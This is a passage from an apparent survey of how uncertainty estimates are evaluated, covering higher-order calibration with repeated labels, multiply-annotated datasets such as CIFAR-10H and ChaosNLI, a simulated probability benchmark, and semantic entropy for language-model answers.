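The calibrated output is "all at 0.5" for the ambiguous scans and "half at 0, half at 1" for the clear ones.

Calibration in this sense makes the usual entropy formulas correct on average. The distributions in f(x) are then the true distributions of the inputs in [x], in the right proportions. The aleatoric estimate is their average entropy, so it equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the group. Their average is the overall label frequency in the group, and the epistemic estimate equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distributions to that frequency. This is the average log-loss regret of a model that predicts the overall frequency for every input in the group. For the clear scans, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, which equals the regret of predicting 0.5 instead of each scan's true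 distribution.

The result requires no assumptions about the data or the kind of model. It also qualifies Jiménez and colleagues' argument about errors that all ensemble members share. Repeated labels can reveal these errors, but only as averages over groups.

Ahdritz and colleagues also prove a converse, that a model must be higher-order calibrated if its aleatoric estimates are correct on average for every concave measure of entropy. Shannon entropy alone is not enough, because if every input has only one possible label and the model always assigns all its probability to a wrong one, the aleatoric estimate is correctly zero even though every prediction is wrong.

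### Using k labels per input

Nobody can observe the full distribution f\*(x), so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker condition that uses k labels per input. The model predicts how the k labels will split among the classes, and k-th-order calibration requires the predicted distribution of splits to match the observed one in each group of inputs. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration. As k grows it approaches the full condition. For problems with two possible classes, the remaining gap is at most 1/√k on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.1 for k = 100.

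The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of uncertainty. Two are enough for a measure based on the Brier score, 4p(1 − p), because its average depends only on the averages of p and p², where p is the true probability. Shannon entropy requires more. For example, suppose half the true probabilities in one group are 0.1 and half are 0.9, while in a second group 32% are 0, 32% are 1 and 36% are 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs and triples of labels agree equally often in each. But the average entropy is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 in the second, and it takes at least four labels per input to distinguish them.

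A model can reach k-th-order calibration by training on sets of k labels or by a simple correction after training. The correction sorts inputs into bins and records how each input's k labels split among the classes. For a new input, it outputs the collection of splits recorded in that input's bin as the second-order distribution. The amount of data needed to guarantee that the correction works grows with the number of possible splits. With ten classes, there are 55 possible splits for two labels and 92,378 for ten.

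Ahdritz and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained a network on ordinary single labels, then used half of CIFAR-10H to correct it and half to test it. They grouped the images into 100 bins by predicted class and confidence. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k, the number of labels per image, increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly odd angles and close crops that people recognise easily, while the most aleatoric images were mostly blurred or ambiguous. The drop in error with larger k mainly confirms the theory, because the correction copies the label distributions from one random half of a dataset and the test compares them with those in the other half.

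### Predicting pairs of answers

A network can also learn to estimate its own epistemic error from pairs of labels. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, showing it the first answer when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer.

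For a clear scan, the model should give "cast" a probability of 0.5 at first and 1 after seeing one doctor say "cast". For an ambiguous scan, it should stay at 0.5, because one doctor's opinion reveals nothing about the other's. The estimated variance of the true probability is

P(first answer is y) × [P(second is y, given that the first is y) − P(first is y)]

This gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the clear scans and zero for the ambiguous ones. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense at predicting pairs exactly when its means and covariances match those of the true probabilities in each group. They call this match second-order calibration, which corresponds to the case k = 2. Standard training methods apply because pairs are observable and the log loss on pairs is a proper scoring rule.

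The variance also limits how many predictions can be far from the true probability. If a calibrated model outputs a variance of 0.0005 for a group of inputs, at most 5% of them can have a true probability more than 0.1 away from the prediction.

Pairs of labels can also test a model that was not trained on pairs. With two labels on the same input, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages (q − p)², where p is the prediction and q the true probability. Its average over a test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average Brier regret. This estimate includes the grouping loss, unlike the rankECE estimator, which multiplies the residuals of neighbouring inputs and measures only calibration error. Johnson and colleagues divide each same-input product by the model's variance estimate and use the average ratio to correct variances that are too small.

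An experiment on CIFAR-10H compared each method's estimated squared error with the actual squared distance between its predictions and the annotators' votes. SNGP, one of the methods compared, is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. A harder version of the experiment added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. All methods trained on the same labels, but only the pair models saw which labels were paired.

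| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimated error did not change. Its ordinary calibration error also stayed at 0.03, so a user could not have detected the increase from these numbers. The pair models were not perfectly calibrated either. Some produced negative variances, which are impossible, until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against them.

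The method extends to free text. Suppose a language model cannot distinguish between certain requests, and a sentence is a possible answer to a tenth of them, with a true probability of 0.2 for those and zero for the rest. A calibrated model gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 at first, and 0.2 once it is given the sentence as one answer to the same request. The first probability divided by the second is 0.1, which is the share of requests for which the sentence can be right. In general, this ratio never exceeds that share, so one minus the ratio is an upper limit on the rate of false answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer on randomly worded true statements about the digits of π, and its rate of false statements was generally slightly below this limit. The ratio cannot exceed 1 for a calibrated model, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the sampled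 statement was malformed.

### Why one label per input is not enough for training

Training second-order distributions by scoring each one against a single observed label is convenient because it needs only ordinary data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied losses that do this in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Johnson and colleagues summarise the result as showing that many such methods give a model no incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully.

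A single label is "cast" half the time for both ambiguous and clear scans, so any given output has the same expected loss in both groups. The same outputs therefore minimise the expected loss in both, and no loss on single labels can make "all at 0.5" the only best output for ambiguous scans and "half at 0, half at 1" the only best output for clear ones.

Two versions of the log loss illustrate the failure. If the loss uses only the average of the second-order distribution, every distribution with an average of 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, so the loss does not favor any of them. The other version averages the log loss over the second-order distribution. A distribution with all its mass at 0.5 then has a loss of 1 bit, while one with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 has an infinite loss, even for the clear scans, where it is correct. The output that minimizes this loss always has zero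 epistemic uncertainty. Evidential methods often add a penalty to prevent this collapse, but the spread of the distribution then depends on the penalty.

Scoring predictions on pairs of labels removes the problem, because the correct prediction then has the lowest expected log loss in both groups. For the clear scans, predicting that the two labels always agree has an expected loss of 1 bit, while treating them as independent has an expected loss of 2 bits. For the ambiguous scans, treating the labels as independent has an expected loss of 2 bits, while predicting that they always agree has an infinite expected loss.

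### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that needs only one label per input. A model with two possible labels is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution Ψ, the event occurs as often as the mean of Ψ predicts:

P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Π(X) is the second-order distribution that the model outputs for input X. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration because it groups inputs by the whole distribution rather than by the mean prediction. Suppose an ensemble has a mean prediction of 0.7 for each of 2,000 patients. Its members agree closely on half of the patients, of whom 80% are ill, and disagree on the other half, of whom 60% are ill. The mean is calibrated over all 2,000, but the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated.

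Hoarau shows that the condition is equivalent to a statement about variance. Let r be the event's frequency in the group and φ a prediction drawn at random from Ψ. Then the model is epistemically calibrated exactly when the average of (r − φ)² equals the variance of Ψ. This sounds like a check on the variance, but the proof shows otherwise:

average of (r − φ)² = (r − mean of Ψ)² + variance of Ψ

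The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving the squared calibration error of the mean. A model can therefore be epistemically calibrated even if it gets every epistemic estimate backwards. This happens when it outputs "half at 0, half at 1" for the ambiguous scans and "all at 0.5" for the clear ones, because the mean and the frequency are 0.5 in both groups.

Hoarau's impossibility theorem follows from the definition. If a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its second-order distribution adds no information about the label to what the mean gives. In the patient example, the members' disagreement did add information, because it predicted whether the mean was too high or too low. The test can therefore detect a bias that varies with the spread, but it cannot confirm that the spread has the right size.

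The estimator, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), clusters inputs for which the ensemble members make similar predictions. In each cluster, it averages the squared differences between the members' predictions and the observed frequency, subtracts the average variance and takes the absolute value. The number of possible clusters grows quickly with the number of members. In a simulation with 10,000 test inputs and a ten-member ensemble, about 200 clusters worked best.

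Hoarau applied the estimator to tasks such as telling ships from all other classes in CIFAR-10. Two dropout-based methods did well, with errors of at most about 0.01, and a random forest scored about 0.04. Part of the forest's score may come from the clustering. Averaging each tree's predictions within a cluster smooths out disagreements that vary from input to input, but the variance term still includes them, so the two terms in the subtraction can differ even when the frequency matches the mean.

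### How fast one can estimate the error

The calibration error for pairs has a simple form when there are two possible labels. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, consider models that output a mean m and an epistemic variance σ². Among inputs with the same output, let η₁ be the average true probability and η₂ the average of its square, which one estimates from how often both labels are 1. The error is

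average of |η₁ − m| + average of |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

Reporting zero variance for the clear scans gives an error of |0.5 − 0.25| = 0.25, as does reporting a variance of 0.25 for the ambiguous ones. For any fixed division into bins, this error is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average error under Ahdritz and colleagues' definition for k = 2. Their original definition is stricter because it limits the error in every bin.

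Without further assumptions, no estimator is reliable for every model and dataset, however many label pairs it uses. If every true probability is 0 or 1, the second label always repeats the first, and the problem reduces to estimating ordinary calibration error, for which no estimator is always reliable either. Ciosek and colleagues address this by adding a little random noise to the model's two outputs, which smooths out sudden jumps. For n inputs with two labels each, the expected error of their estimator is then at most of order (log n)^1.5/√n. They also prove that no estimator can beat order 1/√n in the worst case, so the minimax rate (the best achievable worst-case rate) is known up to the logarithmic factor. The result covers only the noisy model, which users would have to deploy in place of the original. Estimators with fixed bins also reach order 1/√n, but they measure calibration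 relative to those bins.

In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples. The ensemble's variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the correct variance for each output. After they recalibrated it on 20,000 pairs of labels, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

Another simulation shows why the size of the estimate matters as well as the ranking. A clinic must decide which borderline patients to refer to specialists. One type of patient has a true risk near 0.5, and referral is not worthwhile. Each patient of the other type has a true risk near either 0.12 or 0.88, but the model cannot tell which, and referral is worth about 0.23 per patient. The model reported a larger variance for the second type, so it ranked the patients correctly, and an AUROC would not reveal any error. But the variance for the second type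 was less than half what it should have been, which reduced the estimated benefit of referral to about 0.06. A clinic that required an estimated benefit of 0.1 would have referred almost none of these patients.

The definitions differ in what must match among inputs with the same output, and in whether they would catch a model that swaps the outputs for the ambiguous and clear scans:

| Definition | What must match | Labels per input | Catches the swap |
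|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | Mean prediction and label frequency | 1 | No |
| Epistemic calibration | The same, for each second-order distribution separately | 1 | No |
| Second-order calibration of Johnson and Ciosek | Mean and variance of the true probabilities | 2 | Yes |
| k-th-order calibration | Distribution of how k votes split | k | Yes, for k of 2 or more |
| Higher-order calibration | Whole distribution of true probabilities | Unlimited | Yes |

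### Dependence on the grouping

Even perfect higher-order calibration guarantees nothing about a single input. For example, if the ambiguous and clear groups are equally large, three different models can all be perfectly calibrated. The first outputs the spread over the whole population for every scan, with half the scans at 0.5, a quarter at 0 and a quarter at 1. The second separates ambiguous scans from clear ones, but not the clear scans that need a cast from those that don't. The third makes both distinctions.

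| Model | Epistemic estimate, ambiguous scans (bits) | Epistemic estimate, clear scans (bits) | Average regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separates ambiguous from clear | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Also knows which clear scans need a cast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that ignores the scan has the right average, but its epistemic estimate is wrong for every scan. It is the second-order counterpart of a forecaster that always predicts the overall frequency. Scoring the predicted pairs separates it from better models, as a proper scoring rule does for ordinary forecasts. The expected log loss on pairs is 1.81 bits for the model that ignores the scan, 1.5 bits for the one that separates ambiguous from clear scans, and 1 bit for the one that has complete information. A comparison of methods should therefore report this loss alongside the calibration error.

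The table also shows that epistemic uncertainty, in this framework, depends on which inputs the model treats as the same. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this, and regard a model as a complete summary of what the algorithm has learned. That is a reasonable definition, but in practice the evaluator often chooses how to group the inputs. With only 100 bins, images that the network rates at 81% and 89% get the same second-order distribution, so the difference between the network's own predictions counts as part of its epistemic uncertainty.

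The groups are also drawn from one population. If a hospital starts receiving scans from a different machine, the mix of ambiguous and clear scans that receive a prediction of 0.5 may change, and the earlier calibration is no longer guaranteed to hold.

Finally, the repeated labels must be independent given the input. If two doctors label the same scan and one sees the other's answer, they agree more often than they otherwise would, and the calculation counts aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Some labels cannot be repeated. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a patient's health outcome occurs only once.

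## Tests against known label probabilities

Calibration checks average over groups of inputs, even when each input has several labels. Measuring the regret of a single prediction requires a reference probability for that input. Researchers either estimate this probability from labels given by many people or create artificial inputs whose label probabilities they set themselves.

### Datasets with many labels per input

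CIFAR-10H, discussed earlier under second-order calibration, is the best-known collection of repeated labels. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online to label the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each person sorted 200 photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, by clicking one label per photograph. Easy photographs appeared at intervals as a check on attention, and 14 people failed it. The other participants gave 511,400 answers, between 47 and 63 for each photograph. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its photographs are only 32 pixels wide, since people agree so often about sharp photographs that 50 labels would reveal little disagreement. Much of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H therefore probably comes from the low resolution.

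ChaosNLI is a similar dataset for language. Its main task is natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples from three older datasets. For two of these, SNLI and MNLI, they kept only examples on which no more than three of the original five annotators had agreed, so people disagree more about the examples in ChaosNLI than about ordinary ones. In a pilot with 100 SNLI examples on which all five had agreed, the average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI examples in ChaosNLI.

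*Is one annotation enough?* (2022) introduces DCIC, a benchmark of ten image datasets with several annotations per image. Its experiments confirm that several annotations approximate the distribution of labels better than one does. APPA-REAL, which has numerical labels, contains about 7,600 photographs of faces, each with the person's real age and guesses of that age from an average of 38 people. The guesses for each face form a distribution of apparent ages rather than real ages.

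Networks' uncertainty matches these votes poorly. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) correlated the entropy of the votes on each image with the entropy of the network's prediction. Across six ways of estimating the network's uncertainty, the highest correlation was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.35 on ImageNet-16H (photographs with added noise) and 0.005 on CIFAR-N, another relabelled version of CIFAR-10. Training on the vote shares instead of single labels raised the correlations to 0.34, 0.47 and 0.09.

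Mendes and colleagues suggest that people and networks assess uncertainty by fundamentally different mechanisms. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because they also depend on how many people labelled each image and what the votes measure. CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have only about four to six labels per image.

### How many labels are enough

If 90% of all possible annotators would call a photograph "cat", there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five annotators all say "cat" and the dataset records a probability of 1. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.9 × 0.1/n) for n annotators, which is 0.13 for five annotators, 0.04 for 50 and 0.03 for 100.

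These errors also make a model's regret look too large. Suppose a model outputs the true share for this photograph, 0.9, so its regret is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes of five annotators to the model's output still averages 0.106 nats, more than two-thirds of the regret calculated earlier for the blurred photograph of a cat. With 50 annotators, the average falls to 0.010 nats. This excess is the same for every model because it depends only on the true share and the number of votes. Five labels per image can therefore be enough to compare two models over a large test set, but not to measure how far either is from the true shares.

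Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, checked the reliability of small panels using 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each examined the X-rays for nine conditions, and three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. When three of the five had agreed on a finding, the other radiologists gave the majority answer 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the vote suggests. When all five had agreed, the other radiologists gave the same answer 95% of the time. A larger group would probably have disagreed on some of the unanimous findings. Elangovan and colleagues add that when a further expert settles a disagreement between two doctors, that expert provides one more opinion, not a certain answer.

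### What the votes measure

The share of annotators' votes for a label estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would assign it, which can differ from the probability that the label is correct. More votes reduce sampling error but do not remove this difference.

The share of annotators who choose a label can differ from the label's true probability. If every annotator judges perfectly but may give only one label, all of them will answer "cat" for the photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.7, because that is the best guess. The vote share is then 1. People can also disagree about an image whose content is certain. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) attributes the disagreement in CIFAR-10H to differences in human perception. It shows a photograph of a deer that the annotators could not identify, and one of a frog that two people labelled as a horse or a deer although almost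 everyone else recognised it.

The votes contain useful information about the labels. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the vote shares and tested them on other photographs with ordinary labels. Using vote shares instead of single labels reduced the average log loss from 0.7 to 0.5 on photographs from CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on photographs much less like the training set. Part of any gain in accuracy may arise simply because collecting more votes also corrects some wrong labels, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, by Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), points out.

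Instructions also affect the votes. Nie and colleagues told annotators to choose the best category when uncertain, and warned that low estimated accuracy could disqualify them. For the SNLI and MNLI examples, about 40% of applicants failed an entry test, and the researchers later blocked 14% for errors on examples with a nearly unanimous answer. This screening excludes careless people, but it may also exclude people who read sentences in unusual ways, which would make the annotators agree more than the public would.

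The majority label in ChaosNLI differed from the original one for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. In one example, the text describes a woman wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said that the statement follows, but only 7 of the 100 new annotators did. If 7% of all annotators would say so, at least three out of five would do so only about 0.3% of the time. A few such cases are likely to occur by chance among the 10,000 examples that Nie and colleagues selected from, but the two groups may also have understood the task differently.

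The answer format matters too. Pavlovic and colleagues showed handwritten digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, a researcher could count the two answers equally, giving each digit a probability of 0.5, or count "unsure" as half a "yes", giving 4 a probability of 0.67 and 9 a probability of 0.33. Pavlovic and colleagues calculated the probabilities both ways, but a researcher can't tell from the answers alone which is right.

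They also tested reference probabilities that come from a model instead of people. Ambiguous-MNIST contains artificial digits that blend two real ones, with labels sampled from the output of an existing classifier. The human majority disagreed with the classifier's label on about 33% of these images, but with the original label on about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits.

Vote shares are a suitable reference for some tasks, such as predicting how people will interpret a sentence. They are not suitable for predicting whether a patient has a disease, because they show only how much doctors disagree.

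### Simulated cases with exact probabilities

In a simulation, the researcher knows the probability of every outcome exactly. For language models, the difficulty is turning the simulation into text without changing the probabilities. Dai, Tang and colleagues solved this in *ProbabilityBench* (October 2026). They invented rules for three domains: whether a journal accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debt within a year, and whether an AI system has hidden a confidential letter in a file name.

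In each domain, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of causes, and the model sees only some of them. The exact probability of the outcome, given what the model sees, is

P(outcome | visible causes) = (total probability of the matching cases in which the outcome occurs) / (total probability of all matching cases)

where the matching cases are all combinations of causes that agree with the visible ones.

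In the peer-review domain, eight factors such as novelty and clarity add up to a score. A random adjustment from −5 to 5, which the model never sees, stands for chance in reviewers' decisions. It is zero 72% of the time. The journal accepts the paper if the adjusted score is at least 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw. Suppose that the model does not know the novelty of a theoretical paper, and that the other seven factors contribute 10.4 points. Each step up in novelty adds 1.7 points:

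| Novelty | Probability of this level | Score before adjustment | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.48 | 10.4 | 0.05 |
| Substantial | 0.27 | 12.1 | 0.86 |
| Major | 0.25 | 13.8 | 0.98 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.50, which is the exact probability of acceptance when novelty is hidden. If novelty were included in the model's input, the exact probability would be one of the three values in the table. Hiding a cause therefore increases the aleatoric uncertainty by a known amount. Over all papers, the lowest possible error rate (the Bayes error) is 3.4% when the input includes all eight factors, 9.1% when novelty is hidden, and 10.9% when both novelty and technical validity are hidden.

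The file-name domain has too many possible inputs to list, but we can calculate the probability that a file name contains a hidden letter. An AI system writes a random 16-letter code into each file name. Half the time, it replaces one letter of the code, at a position that depends on the type of report, with the confidential letter. Suppose an auditor knows only that the confidential letter is between a and h, and finds an h at that position. The chance of an h there is 1/8 if the system hid the letter and 1/26 if it did not. The probability that it hid the letter is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/26), or about 0.765.

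A program turns the visible causes into a short memo, using a fixed phrase for each value. The exact probability still applies to the memo because the wording depends only on the visible causes, so it cannot leak the hidden ones, and a reader can recover every visible cause from it. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in the paper, and the model has to learn to ignore them.

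### How close current models come

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each 25 example memos with their outcomes. Eight were ordinary language models, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. They measured each model's log-loss regret, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probability to the model's. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average regret in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two domains. Decision models were usually better at low prices, and spending more did not always produce better probabilities.

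A separate experiment varied the number of examples from 0 to 50 for two of the models. In peer review, the average regret of Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411 nats. The published entropies imply that always forecasting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, regardless of the memo, would give a regret of about 0.36 nats, so Luna with 50 examples did worse than this constant forecast. Luna also did best without examples in the file-name domain, but both models improved with more examples in credit risk.

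Dai and colleagues do not explain why Luna got worse. The examples show only outcomes, which are partly random, so Luna may have mistaken chance patterns for rules and become too confident. Without examples, Luna had no information about the invented rule, so its low regret presumably came from general knowledge, such as that journals prefer sound papers to flawed ones. A model's regret on this benchmark therefore depends partly on how well an invented rule matches ordinary expectations.

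Exact probabilities can also reveal that a model has seen the test answers. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write prediction programs and gave it the test labels in some runs. One program from these runs predicted every credit-risk outcome correctly by looking it up. Its expected accuracy, the average true probability of the labels it chose, was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would reach. In the file-name domain, an agent without the answers worked out the position rule from 50 examples and reached the highest possible expected accuracy, 98.1%.

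The benchmark is a limited test of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how large a model's regret is, but Dai and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate that regret.

### Testing the measuring instruments

Because the true probabilities are known, the benchmark can also test measures researchers use on real data, such as multicalibration error. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated overall and within each of many subgroups, such as companies in one industry. The estimate uses the same weighted gaps in bins as the expected calibration error, but takes the largest gap in any subgroup instead of adding them up.

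Dai and colleagues applied this estimate to the true probabilities, whose multicalibration error is zero by definition, and got a positive value at every sample size they tried. The same sampling error that inflates the expected calibration error causes this, and here the estimate is the largest of several hundred gaps that arise by chance. A positive multicalibration error on real data therefore means little unless it exceeds what a perfect forecaster would get from a sample of the same size.

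Two common estimators of the Bayes error, which compare each case with its nearest neighbours in the data, also did poorly. They give a range for the Bayes error, and even with 4,000 cases that range was often entirely above the true value. A model's 0–1 regret is its error rate minus the Bayes error, so overestimating the Bayes error makes the regret look too small.

The benchmark also tests the correction that Ahdritz and colleagues proposed for second-order distributions. This correction records how the k labels for each input split within each bin. Suppose every input in a bin has a true probability of 0.5. With two labels per input, the share of positive labels is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. If these shares are treated as the true probabilities, half of them are wrong by 0.5, so the average error is 0.25, even if the recorded shares match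 the expected ones perfectly.

In the credit-risk domain with two labels per input, the fitted distribution was 0.017 away from the correct distribution of label shares, but 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of labels increased. It is a mistake to read the raw label shares as a second-order distribution, but two labels are still enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, because the formula given earlier removes the sampling variation.

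### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Uncertainty estimates are harder to test on a language model's free-text answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A common way to measure uncertainty is to generate several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy across the groups, called the semantic entropy. Researchers usually evaluate this measure by how well it predicts which answers are wrong, scored by AUROC.

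This proxy task has a sound basis for questions with one correct answer. The true distribution gives that answer a probability of 1, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and the model's log-loss regret is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that high entropy must then mean high regret. For example, if the model gives no answer more than 50%, its regret is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model with low entropy can still have high regret if it is confident and wrong, but this cannot happen often if its average loss is low.

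The argument fails when a question has several correct answers. For instance, several drugs are suitable for type 2 diabetes, so a model that gives each drug the right probability has high entropy but no regret. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from the predictive distribution alone can distinguish high regret from low. Any prediction over K answers has zero regret if it matches the true distribution, but a regret of at least ln K if the only correct answer is the one given the lowest probability.

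To test this on real questions, they needed reference distributions for the answers, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from one dataset (MAQA\*) and 2,553 from another (AmbigQA\*). They then measured how often an uncertainty score correctly ranks two questions by the model's true regret, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover six language models, or two ensembles of three models each:

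| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random, which is accurate for the ensembles on MAQA\*, but the scores kept some information on AmbigQA\*. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the questions behind MAQA\*, also found a smaller drop on AmbigQA and attributes it to the fact that most AmbigQA questions call for a single answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the regret worse than chance.

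The weak point of this test is the reference distribution. A model that always answers "Elsa" has infinite log-loss regret because it gives "Anna" a probability of zero, but its answer is never wrong and few users would count the zero probability as an error. The number of times Wikipedia mentions a drug also doesn't show how likely it is to suit a patient. Tomov and colleagues checked that other text collections give similar frequencies, which supports the counting but not the assumption that these frequencies are the correct probabilities. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution as their training data grow.

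### Later studies of ambiguous questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Why Don't You Know?* by counting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks information needed to answer it, so the correct response is to ask for clarification.

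The test covered 16 uncertainty scores on five models. Each score was rated by its prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when the model withholds its most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them in the best possible order. Ratios ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on questions with one answer, but every score did worse on questions with several answers, where the range was 0.26 to 0.43. Asking the model to state its confidence was among the best methods for questions with one answer, at 0.61, but the worst for questions with several, at 0.26.

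These results support Tomov and colleagues' main claim but not its strongest version. Ambiguity made every score less useful for finding wrong answers, though none became useless. The two studies measure different things, and a score can help identify wrong answers while giving almost no information about how far the model's probabilities are from a reference distribution.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, by Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), confirms that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions. When the researchers also gave the error predictor a label for whether the question was ambiguous, its prediction–rejection ratio rose by more than 0.10 for some scores. They also report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous, although Tomov and colleagues used it as their unambiguous dataset. The uncertainty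 scores detected ambiguity poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC on AmbigQA was about 0.54, compared with more than 0.7 for the model's internal activity.

Other researchers test estimates of aleatoric uncertainty by using them to detect ambiguous questions. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), estimates based on the variety of a model's answers correlated substantially with its epistemic uncertainty. This is a problem but not a surprising one, since a model that does not know the answer also gives varied answers. An estimate based on the different ways to interpret the question had a weaker correlation. However, detecting ambiguity is a proxy task, because it shows only whether a question has several answers, not how likely each one is.

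The choice of questions can also change how well a method appears to work. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a prediction depends on the model's weights. On TruthfulQA, whose questions often have a tempting wrong answer, the paper's combined score had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, although it was only 0.63. On TriviaQA, the combined score performed close to chance.

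Population statistics can supply reference probabilities without relying on annotators or word counts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factual questions, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic ones, such as the sex of a computer science graduate in the United States. Probabilistic questions have no single correct answer, but records of graduates give the correct distribution, so a researcher can calculate the model's regret on each question. This method works only for quantities that someone has counted.

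## Comparison with retrained models and with exact Bayesian inference

Vote shares and simulated cases give an input's true label probabilities, which are enough to measure a model's regret on that input but not to determine what second-order distribution the model should output. The input has only one true conditional distribution, but a model that has not learned it should report some spread. Higher-order calibration specifies how much spread only for groups of inputs, whose true distributions vary. For a single input, researchers use two other references: the spread of predictions among networks trained on different datasets from the same source, and the exact Bayesian posterior, which follows from the training data and a prior distribution over the weights.

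Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, compare the two ideas on a simple problem, estimating the probability of an event whose true probability is 0.35. If the event occurs in four of ten trials, the usual estimate is 0.4. Over many repeats of the ten trials, such estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.15, which measures how much the estimate varies with the data. A Bayesian who starts with a mild preference for values near 0.5 (a Beta(2, 2) prior) gets a posterior centred on 0.43. Its standard deviation of 0.13 measures the uncertainty about the probability that remains after seeing these ten trials. After 10,000 trials, both standard deviations are about 0.005.

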